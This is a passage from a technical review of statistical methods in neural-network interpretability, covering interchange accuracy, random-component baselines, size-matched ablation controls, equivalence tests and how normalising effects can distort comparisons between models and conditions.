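| Lower bound | 0.90 | 114% | 126% |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | 103% | 105% |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 40% | 21% |
| Whole range | 0.72 | 48% | 32% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the poor hypotheses look much worse when the dummy sets the lower limit.

With a weak model, this ratio has the same small-denominator problem as the fraction recovered. If task accuracy is 0.70 and the dummy scores 0.66, an interchange accuracy of 0.68 becomes 50% and one of 0.72 becomes 150%. The standard error of 1.5 points becomes 37 points after rescaling, even if both limits are known exactly. If task accuracy is 0.60, below the dummy's score, the scale reverses, so an interchange accuracy of 0.60 becomes 100% and one of 0.72 becomes −100%. Reporting interchange accuracy, the dummy's score and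 task accuracy separately avoids these problems.

### Searches that fit models without the skill

Geiger and colleagues had already tested whether alignment search could find an algorithm in networks with random weights. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to determine whether both pairs match or both differ. The networks' accuracy was 50%, which is chance. The search couldn't raise interchange accuracy when the hidden layer was small. Interchange accuracy did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search had many more random features to use.

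Geiger and colleagues conclude that the method can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That conclusion is reasonable for the small networks, but the result for wide networks is a reason for caution with large language models.

A more flexible search makes the problem much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replace the rotation with an invertible neural network, which transforms the activations before the swap and reverses the transformation afterwards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the task, some such map makes the two match. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then determine the input, so an unrestricted map can make the swap produce the required output even if the network never computed the algorithm's variables.

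The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, since the algorithm and the network must agree when nothing is swapped. Interchange accuracy doesn't measure this agreement, and flexible maps can fit models that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task and swapped the variable that represents the order of the names. They tested four Pythia models, of which the two larger ones (160 and 410 million parameters) learned the task and the two smaller ones (31 and 70 million) didn't. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained versions of all four. They also fitted the two smaller trained models, though less well than the untrained ones.

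The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had a nearly perfect score throughout training. Scores for rotations followed the model's accuracy more closely, although they sometimes exceeded it. This makes rotations the safer choice for a weak model, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that the right map is the one whose scores follow the model's accuracy more closely.

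Flexible maps can also hide which algorithm a competent model uses. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to solve a logic task using one of two algorithms, and it reached an accuracy above 99.9%. At the layer trained to encode the variables, the algorithm the network was trained to use scored nearly perfectly with rotations, while the other scored about 0.75. With flexible maps, the two scores were almost the same.

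In the main experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When they used separate sets of names, even the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, which showed that its earlier fit was false. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100%, and a rotation scored reasonably high. A study of a weak model should therefore test the learned subspace on new names or values, and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model.

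A low score can also result from a failed search. In one of five other training runs of this model, the search with the flexible map found no good alignment even though the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they hadn't tuned the search well enough.

### Measuring competence with interventions

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) adapt interchange accuracy to measure competence. They call a model competent at a task if its answers depend on the property that determines the right answer and not on irrelevant ones.

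They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in a missing word, on 14 kinds of relation between words. In "A laser is a [blank] which creates coherent light", the relation is "is a" and the expected answer is "device". They trained a small classifier to detect each relation in the model's final layer. They then changed the activations slightly so that the classifier no longer detected the relation, and compared the model's most probable words before and after.

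A competent model should change all its predictions when it loses the relevant relation and none when it loses one of the other 13. If u is the share of predictions that survive the relevant intervention, and v is the average share that survives the others, then

competence = [(1 − u) + 13v] / 14

This formula doesn't include the correct answers, so a model could be wrong on every prompt and still score 1.

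BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, with nearly identical average accuracy of about 0.31. Davies and colleagues compare these scores with 1/14, or 0.07, for a model whose predictions always change. They conclude that both models are much more competent than one that doesn't distinguish relevant relations from irrelevant ones. But the formula gives very different scores to other models that make no such distinction:

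| Predictions that survive, whatever the relation | Competence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 |
| 31% | 0.33 |
| 36% | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.93 |

BERT's and RoBERTa's scores could therefore come from interventions that have the same effect for every relation. An intervention that does nothing would score far higher than either model.

If a weak model gives several words nearly equal probability, a small change to the activations can reorder them, whichever relation the researcher targets. This lowers v, and therefore the competence score, even if the model uses the right relation.

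Davies and colleagues found that, across the 14 tasks, the difference in competence between the two models had a rank correlation of 0.508 with the difference in accuracy, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064). Reporting u and v separately would give a clearer test, because selective use of the relevant relation requires u to be lower than v.

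## Comparison with random components and random perturbations

BERT's competence score looked high compared with that of a model whose predictions always change, but unremarkable compared with that of an intervention that affects every relation equally. Patching and ablation effects need similar comparisons. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.15, we can't conclude from this alone that the head is special, because ablating any other head, or any perturbation of the same size at the same point in the network, might have had the same effect.

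### What researchers randomise

Random baselines differ in which properties they share with the real intervention, and each tests a different alternative explanation. The norm of a perturbation is its length as a vector.

| Baseline | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Number of heads or neurons | Any heads would do |
| Layer-matched components | Number of heads in each layer | Any heads in those layers would do |
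| Random circuits | Number of edges or heads kept | Any subset of this size would do |
| Random directions | Place and norm of the change | Any push of this size would do |
| Shuffled perturbations | Place, norm and set of values | The same numbers in other channels would do |
| Sign-flipped perturbations | Place, norm and size of the change in each channel | The same changes with random signs would do |

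If k of B random draws have an effect at least as large as the real one, the usual p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of random sets drawn. With 99 draws, it is 1/100, or 0.01. If a few random sets include components the model relies on heavily, the distribution of effects has a long tail, and ranks are safer than standard deviations. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measures how neurons in a code-writing model respond to Python constructs. Wilam interprets a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of results obtained after shuffling the labels that mark which prompts use the construct.

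### What dividing by the total effect changes

Let X be the effect, in logits, of a randomly chosen component, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let T be the total effect. The fraction recovered by a random component is X/T, which has mean μ/T and standard deviation σ/|T|. A small total effect therefore widens the distribution of fractions for random components by the same factor as it enlarges the fraction for the component under study.

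Suppose restoring a random head in the worked example changes the logit difference by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both conditions. The model has 144 heads, like GPT-2 small.

| | Strong condition | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of random heads, as a fraction recovered | 3% | 33% |
| Random heads expected to recover at least 50% | 0 of 144 | about 10 of 144 |
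| Fraction recovered by the head in the example | 5% | 50% |
| Its percentile among random heads | 93rd | 93rd |

The 50% that made the head look like the core of the mechanism is something about ten heads would reach by chance.

The percentile is the same in both columns because dividing every effect by the same positive number doesn't change their order. A negative total effect reverses the order. The percentile is therefore useful alongside the fraction recovered in a weak condition. However, the order can change if a study computes a ratio for each prompt and then averages, because prompts with tiny total effects may shift some components' averages more than others.

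The percentile doesn't show how large the effect is. A head that adds 0.003 logits is also at the 93rd percentile if the random heads' effects have a standard deviation of 0.002. Readers also need the effect in logits and the spread of the random effects.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a copying task and an arithmetic task, with 200 prompts each. In the copying task, the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and should write the fourth. It was right on 99.5% of prompts. In the arithmetic task, it should add two numbers from 1 to 20, and it got every prompt wrong.

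With accuracy so close to its floor and ceiling, Huang used the log-probability of the right answer instead, which averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm.)

Huang set each head's output to zero in turn, chose the five heads whose ablation did the most damage on 100 copying prompts, and measured their effects on the other 100. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected five.

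| Heads | Average effect on held-out copying prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 nats | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

No random draw of either kind reached 0.412, so both p-values are 0.001, the minimum for 1,000 draws. Each figure averages the effects of ablating heads one at a time, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of ablating all five at once.

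The random draws did not exclude the selected heads, so about one draw in six would contain at least one of them. Those five heads account for roughly half of the random average, since 5 × 0.412 / 144 is 0.014. The other 139 heads average about 0.015. The layer-matched draws exclude the selected heads and still average 0.051, so heads in those layers tend to matter more than most. Four of the selected heads are in the first two layers, so the layer-matched comparison is more informative.

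The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. By this measure, the selected heads averaged 0.139 nats and random heads 0.011, with p = 0.078. Intervening on the selected heads therefore also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats. Huang reran the test once with 500 prompts per task, having committed to reporting the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. Intervening on the selected heads still damaged copying more than intervening on either kind of random draw.

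The arithmetic task's low clean performance may hide some specificity. A log-probability of −0.83 is a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 is about 0.06%. If an ablation lowers the logit of a one-token answer by 0.5, the log-probability falls by about 0.31 nats from −0.83 and by 0.50 from −7.44. A head that lowered both answers' logits equally would therefore appear to matter more for arithmetic.

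Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 that copied correctly on 90% of prompts and also failed all the arithmetic. The five heads selected in this model had an average effect of 0.586 nats, compared with 0.080 for random heads and 0.054 for layer-matched ones. Their specificity was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The failure to find robust specificity in GPT-2 small therefore does not generalize, even to closely related models.

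The study began with an audit of existing ablation code, which found that the code ablated the wrong quantity. GPT-2 joins the outputs of the twelve heads in a layer and multiplies them by a matrix, so every number in the result can contain contributions from all twelve. The code zeroed a head-sized block of numbers after this multiplication instead of before it. On copying, its effects for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct effects, and none of its top five heads were in the correct top five. A random baseline wouldn't have exposed the error, because the same code would have ablated the wrong numbers for the random heads too. Huang's corrected version checks that only the intended head's numbers change before the multiplication.

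### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Huang's comparison would have been uninformative if it had used the same prompts to select the heads and to test them. The five heads with the largest measured effects by definition have a higher average effect than any other five, so no random draw could beat them. With 1,000 draws, the p-value would be about 0.001 even if no head had any true effect.

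Selection also inflates the measured effect. Suppose no head has a true effect, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.05 logits. The five largest of 144 will average about 0.11 logits on the prompts used to choose them, but their expected average on new prompts is zero. In the worked example, 0.11 logits is 4% of the total effect in the strong condition and 36% in the weak one.

Testing on new prompts from the same template removes the sampling error, but the result still depends on the template. Huang's held-out prompts have the same form as the others and use the same pool of words. *Copying Before Suppression* describes a stricter procedure.

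*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a period in training when a model performs below chance. It screens heads on one set of prompts, ranks the remaining heads on a second and measures the final effect on a third, with separate names and sentence templates for each set. The screening considers only whether replacing a head raises or lowers the score, so a head gains no further advantage from an unusually large effect on a few prompts.

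### Matching the size of the disturbance

Two sets with the same number of components can cause disturbances of very different sizes. This matters especially for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned vectors. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), the control adds random features until their combined contribution has nearly the same norm as the combined contribution of the features under study, so both ablations remove about the same amount from the residual stream.

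Adjusting for perturbation size can reverse a conclusion. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares the most rarely active features of a trained autoencoder with equally rare features of an untrained one. Measured by KL divergence, the trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones (95% interval 0.46–0.96). Dividing each effect by the norm of its perturbation raised the ratio to 1.69 (1.17–2.50). This adjustment may not completely remove the influence of size, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the norm for small perturbations, so a larger perturbation still has a larger effect per unit of norm. Comparing perturbations of equal norm avoids this problem.

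A random direction of equal norm can still be too weak a baseline, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and an ordinary random direction does not reflect this pattern. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore tests directions built from real activations, or from random vectors with the same pattern of variation. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the difference between the activations on two unrelated prompts as its most stringent baseline. Such differences should not represent any particular concept, but they have the same pattern of variation as real activations.

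Learned subspaces need a similar control. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional activation space contains, on average, k/d of the squared difference between two runs' activations. With 8 of 4,000 dimensions, that is 0.2%, so patching the subspace should do almost nothing.

Chlon and colleagues matched their random controls to the learned intervention in number of dimensions and norm. When Qwen2.5-7B predicted the next symbol in a binary sequence, patching a learned subspace at layer 24 restored 0.880 of the logit difference, against −0.047 for random subspaces and −0.014 for random vectors. On their other task, the learned subspace restored only 0.254 and random subspaces 0.008. The 95% intervals for learned and random subspaces are far apart on both tasks, even though the learned subspace restored less than a third as much on the second.

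### Shuffled perturbations in an image model

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, asked how much ablation damage depends on what a block computed. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence recurrently. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, classifies 82.2% of 50,000 test images correctly.

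Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its average x̄, which is the same as adding a perturbation Δ = x̄ − x. Kousar and Zia also ran the model with the numbers in Δ shuffled among the channels. The shuffled perturbation has exactly the same norm and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. For each block, they defined

content effect C = accuracy with the shuffled perturbation − accuracy with the real ablation

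A positive C means the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one. Ablating one block of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled perturbations did nearly the same damage. The most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while shuffling in the same place lowered it by 1.29. This block seems to rank as the most important under the usual reading because ablating it is a large perturbation at a sensitive place in the network.

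Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two classifiers with attention but no Mamba blocks, because a baseline that always matched the real ablation would be useless.

| Model | Average damage per block | Average C | Blocks with a significant C | Largest C, ignoring sign | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | −0.02 | 1 of 12 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | +0.07 | 8 of 12 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
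| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | −0.11 | 7 of 12 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

The test can therefore detect content. The average C is close to zero in all three models, but in Swin-T and DeiT-Small this is partly because large positive and negative effects cancel.

A negative C doesn't mean that a block's content is harmful. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, performance fell by 1.4 points with the real ablation and 10.1 with the shuffled one. Shuffling can put large values into channels where values are normally small, which may disrupt the network. Randomly flipping the sign of each channel avoids moving values between channels. In MambaVision-T, sign-flipped perturbations gave almost the same average C as shuffled ones (−0.005 compared with −0.016). However, about half the channels keep their original sign, so a sign-flipped perturbation is also closer to the real one.

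One shuffle is not enough. For the first block of Swin-T, a single shuffle gave a C of +1.65, while the average of ten gave +0.32.

The last column of the table scales the content effects by the damage. If d is a block's damage and v is the sampling variance of its C, then

content share = √[Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d²]

with both sums over all blocks. A share of 0 means that shuffled perturbations reproduce the damage of every block, and a share of 1 means that the content effects are as large as the damage. By this measure, MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T. Its content effects are small largely because losing one block does so little damage.

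The content share also becomes unreliable when its denominator is small. In the largest MambaVision model, where the average damage is only 0.11 points, the share is 0.25 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.46. Sampling noise alone would produce an uncorrected share of about 0.32.

### What a null result can show

When a difference isn't statistically significant, the true difference may be zero, or the study may be too noisy to detect it. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, called the margin, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin of zero. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the allowed range.

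| 90% interval for real minus scrambled effect, in logits | Conclusion with a margin of ±0.10 |
|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.25 | Undecided |
| −0.04 to 0.06 | Equivalent |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | A real difference, but within the margin |
| 0.12 to 0.30 | A difference larger than the margin |

Kousar and Zia chose a margin of ±0.10 percentage points after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the runs with ten. For MambaVision-T, the interval for the average C was −0.044 to +0.016, well inside the margin.

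They also raise the serious objection that the test's fixed margin favours blocks that do little. If ablating a block does 0.08 points of damage, all of it could come from the lost content and still fall within the margin. This can make a pass misleading. The largest MambaVision model passes with an average C of +0.037 (interval +0.016 to +0.058), but that is about a third of the average damage per block, and the interval excludes zero.

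The same objection applies to a weak condition. In the worked example, a margin of 0.1 logits is 3% of the total effect in the strong condition and 33% in the weak one. A margin of 10% of the total effect would be 0.3 logits in the strong condition but only 0.03 in the weak one. If 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.05, the 90% interval extends 0.08 logits either side of the estimate. That is precise enough for the strong condition, but the weak one would need at least 3,000 prompts, and with fewer the conclusion is often "undecided".

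Even a convincing null result applies only to the metric and intervention tested. In MambaVision-T, real and shuffled ablations had nearly the same effect on accuracy and on the rank of the right class, but their effects on log-probability differed for almost every block, by up to 0.1 nats. Kousar and Zia interpret this as a change in confidence that leaves the order of the classes unchanged.

The blocks' content also matters much more when several are missing. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled perturbations in the same six places reduced it by only 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia kept the perturbations aligned by using the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage. A null result for one block may therefore mean that other blocks can compensate for its loss.

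### Hypothesis tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs. Two came from GPT-2 small, one for identifying indirect objects and one for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt ("greater-than"). The other two came from small transformers, one for repeating a sequence ("induction") and one for completing Python argument names.

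Three of the tests are strict:

- equivalence: the circuit outscores the full model on about half the prompts (40–60%);
- independence: once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's score;
- minimality: no edge in the circuit matters as little as edges from random paths added to it.

They also tested whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size at least 90% of the time. They drew the random circuits either from the rest of the model or from the whole model.

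| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Worse to remove than random, rest of model | Worse to remove than random, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass | not reported | not reported |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail | yes | yes |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail | yes | yes |
| Python argument names | fail | fail | pass | yes | no |

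The circuits from trained models are clearly better than random ones but fall short of the ideal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Larger random circuits made the comparison more demanding. The two GPT-2 small circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Python circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

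The effect of removing a circuit was harder to interpret. When activations were replaced with ones from altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 small circuit changed the output more than removing the entire model did. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

Their equivalence test also starts from the opposite assumption to Kousar and Zia's. Shi and colleagues assume that the circuit and the model are equivalent and look for evidence against it, so the circuit tends to pass when there are too few prompts. Kousar and Zia assume a difference larger than the margin, so they can't establish equivalence with too little data. The circuit is also more likely to pass the independence test when data are scarce. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real failure.

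A circuit can pass the equivalence test without reproducing the model's errors. For example, a circuit that always produces a logit difference of 0.3 in the weak condition would pass, because it would outscore the model on half the prompts.

### How hard a random circuit is to beat

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

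This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers drew the random edges uniformly, without requiring them to connect. A path works only if all its edges are present, so if a random set keeps a share k of the edges, a path of L edges survives with a probability of about k^L. Copying typically uses two heads in sequence, so its path has three edges, from the input to the first head, from the first head to the second, and from the second head to the output.

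| Model | Edges kept | Chance that a given three-edge path survives |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.002% |

These probabilities show why most scattered edges are useless, but they aren't the chances that a random set of edges can reproduce the model's behavior, because many different paths could produce it. Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by building their random circuits from complete paths between input and output.

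Beating random sets of scattered edges also doesn't show that a circuit is the only possible mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits separately for rare and common words, repeating each extraction three times. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for the same frequency group shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, yet every circuit beat the random sets.

Some edges were found for only one frequency range. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions improved accuracy far more than adding the same number of random edges. But 81–97% of the improvement carried over to words of other frequencies, so these edges were useful but not specialised for that range.

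Comparing circuits with random sets didn't distinguish strong models from weak ones either. Pythia-70m copied correctly on only 30–67% of prompts, depending on word frequency, but its circuits also outperformed every random set.

The number of random circuits also limits the conclusion. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that its circuits for indirect objects and greater-than were more faithful than 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's heads. The random sampling was repeated ten times. If that means ten random circuits of each size, even winning all ten comparisons would be weak evidence that a circuit beats more than 80% of random ones, since a circuit that beats exactly 80% would win all ten 11% of the time. Rejecting that possibility at the 5% level requires at least 14 wins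 in a row.

Unused components make a baseline easier still. Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders commonly have "dead" features, which never activate or almost never do. Suppose a share u of the components has no effect and the rest all have positive effects. A component that beats a share q of the active ones then beats

u + (1 − u)q

of all components. If 80% are dead, a perfectly ordinary active feature, with q = 50%, appears at the 90th percentile. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by drawing its random comparison features only from the active ones.

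Another task's circuit can be a much harder comparison than random components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. They found each circuit on 1,000 prompts and tested it on 200 others. Their random control has the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit but contains none of its components. They define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / clean accuracy

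By this measure, circuits of heads and MLP blocks mattered for most tasks. But when Li and Subramani identified circuits with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits for different tasks shared many of the same MLP blocks, which the model seems to need for almost everything. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

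The reliance on MLP blocks also makes it hard to build a matched control. Only 26 of Gemma-2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, but they make up more than 90% of its EAP-IG circuits. A circuit of about 20 components would leave too few MLP blocks for a random set with the same composition, so the control for this model is probably not fully matched.

Dividing by clean accuracy creates a further problem when the model is weak. Li and Subramani also followed a model through training and found necessity hard to interpret, because accuracy was near chance for most of training. If a model gets 25% on four-option questions, a five-point difference between the circuit and the random set gives a necessity of 20%, even if the model was only guessing. At 90% accuracy, the same difference gives a necessity of less than 6%.

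## Comparing models, tasks and prompts with different clean performance

Researchers often compare the drops in performance in two conditions and claim that a head matters more in one than in the other. If clean performance differs between the conditions, the drops start at different points on the scale, and the difference between them may come from the scale rather than the head.

### When a change of scale reverses the comparison

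Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the factors are the condition and whether the head is present. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrated the problem with a hypothetical memory experiment where people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds in two conditions. In one condition, recall starts lower and falls further, so forgetting seems faster there, but recall is only an indirect measure of the information left in memory. Loftus drew four possible increasing curves relating recall to the remaining information. Forgetting was faster in that condition with two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions with another, and slower with the last.

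Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h shortens a 100-kilometre drive by 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only 14.

The same thing happens in the worked example. If removing the head lowers the logit difference by 0.15 on every prompt, accuracy falls from 93.3% to 92.3% in the strong condition and from 56.0% to 53.0% in the weak one. The table expresses these two drops in four ways.

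| Measure of the drop | Strong condition | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of accuracy | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Logits, from Φ(m/2) | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Log odds of a correct answer | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| Relative increase in errors | 15% | 7% |

All four rows use the same four accuracies, but the head matters three times as much in the weak condition by the first measure and less than half as much by the last.

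Equal drops are no safer, because losing the same number of points takes a larger shift in logits in the strong condition.

Loftus's rule is that only crossover interactions survive every increasing change of scale. In an ablation study, a crossover can take two forms:

- The head helps in one condition and hurts in the other.
- The strong condition starts above the weak one but ends below it when the head is missing.

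For example, suppose accuracy falls from 93% to 50% in the strong condition and from 56% to 53% in the weak one. The range from 50% to 93% contains the range from 53% to 56%, so the drop is larger in the strong condition on any scale that increases with accuracy. Ablating a single head rarely lowers accuracy this much, so in most comparisons the strong condition's range doesn't contain the weak one's.

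The second form of crossover also requires the same curve to link the internal quantity to the score in both conditions. A two-option test and a four-option test don't share that curve. The first form, a change of sign, needs only an increasing curve in each condition, so it is the safest kind of difference to report between different tasks.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the warning to the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design. In the worked example, the condition changes accuracy by 38 points on average and the head changes it by 2. The interaction, which is half the difference between the head's two effects, is the smallest, at 1 point.

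Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline category for cases where a factor seems to have no effect in one condition. These cases formally count as crossovers, but they depend on proving that the effect is exactly zero. This is especially hard when performance is at chance or ceiling, where a test can easily miss a small effect. A paper has this kind of result if it finds that a head is important when the model performs well but irrelevant when it performs at chance.

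Such misreadings are probably common. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 interactions from the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing, and only four were clear crossovers. They also asked 100 psychology students and academics to interpret invented results, and four of them recognised that a change of scale could remove the interaction.

Psychologists cannot directly measure the information in a person's memory, but interpretability researchers can read an open model's logits, and the contributions of heads to the logits roughly add up. The equal drops of 0.15 logits are therefore better evidence about mechanism than the drops of 1.0 and 3.0 points. This argument applies only within a single model, because logits in different models may not be on the same scale.

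### Which changes each metric ignores

Suppose one model's logits are all twice another's. Accuracy and the fraction recovered are the same in both models, but the head's effect in logits is twice as large in the first, even though its role is otherwise the same. This is a good reason to normalise effects before comparing models.

Normalising by the total effect creates a different problem. If the rest of the network does less to separate the clean and corrupted runs, the total effect can halve while the head's contribution stays fixed, which doubles the fraction recovered.

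| What differs between two conditions | Accuracy lost | Logits lost | Fraction recovered | Rank among random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits are twice as large | Same | Doubles | Same | Same |
| The logit difference is 1 higher in every run | Usually changes | Same | Same | Same |
| The total effect is half as large, with every tested head's effect unchanged | Usually changes | Same | Doubles | Same |

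No column stays the same in all three rows except the rank, which doesn't show how large the effect is.

A low average logit difference can come from small logits or from poor performance, and the total effect alone doesn't distinguish them. In the next table, the middle column shows the strong condition with every logit divided by ten.

| | Strong | Strong, logits divided by 10 | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
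| Average clean logit difference | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation across prompts | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Clean accuracy | 93% | 93% | 56% |
| Logits lost without the head | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Fraction of the total effect | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Logits lost / standard deviation | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Dividing by the total effect corrects for the smaller logits in the middle column but inflates the head's role in the weak condition. Dividing by the standard deviation handles both cases here, but it would make the same head look less important on prompts that vary more in difficulty, because their standard deviation is larger.

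Log-probability allows some comparisons that accuracy doesn't. Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as margins increase, and Loftus shows that knowing a curve is S-shaped helps no more than knowing only that it increases. But log-probability rises more and more slowly as the right answer's logit increases relative to the rest of the vocabulary. So if the condition that starts higher has the larger drop in log-probability, it must also have the larger drop in logits, while a larger drop in the condition that starts lower is ambiguous.

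So the scale can't explain why ablating Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small lowered log-probability more on copying than on arithmetic, though sampling error still could.

### Normalising changed the ranking of models

A comparison of methods for input attribution shows how much normalising can matter in practice. These methods rank the words of an input by their influence on the output. A common test removes the words one by one, starting with the highest ranked, and averages the resulting drop in the model's output f:

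score = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top i words)]

with i running from 1 to N, the number of words. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful ranking.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) use two toy models to show that the score also depends on the model. Each model computes a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. A perfect ranking scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second gets most of its output from one input and loses that share at the first removal.

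Their remedy is to search for the orders of removal that give the lowest and highest possible scores, and then compute

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest scores are 0.50 and 0.35, so a perfect ranking now gets 1 in both models. In real classifiers, the highest possible score on short Yelp reviews was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second.

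Edin and colleagues used five datasets to compare rankings before and after normalising the scores. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 for rankings of models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods within a model. They found eleven published studies that had compared raw scores between models.

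In patching, too, dividing by the total effect preserves the ranking of components within a condition but can reverse a comparison between conditions.

Unlike the fraction recovered, the normalised score can't fall outside 0 to 1 if the search is exhaustive. But a narrow range still magnifies errors. An error of 0.05 in the raw score becomes 20 percentage points in the first toy model and 9 in the second. Normalised scores can also differ between models. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another, and Edin and colleagues can only speculate about the cause.

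### One circuit in a base model and its fine-tuned versions

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) compares four models with clean accuracies from 66% to 82%. The base model is LLaMA-7B, and the other three are versions of it, with Vicuna fine-tuned on user conversations and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. The prompts describe seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the".

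They found a circuit of 72 heads in LLaMA and one of 175 heads in Goat. They tested the same heads in all four models, replacing the output of every other head with its average and leaving the MLP layers intact. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Full model | LLaMA circuit | Faithfulness | Goat circuit | Faithfulness |
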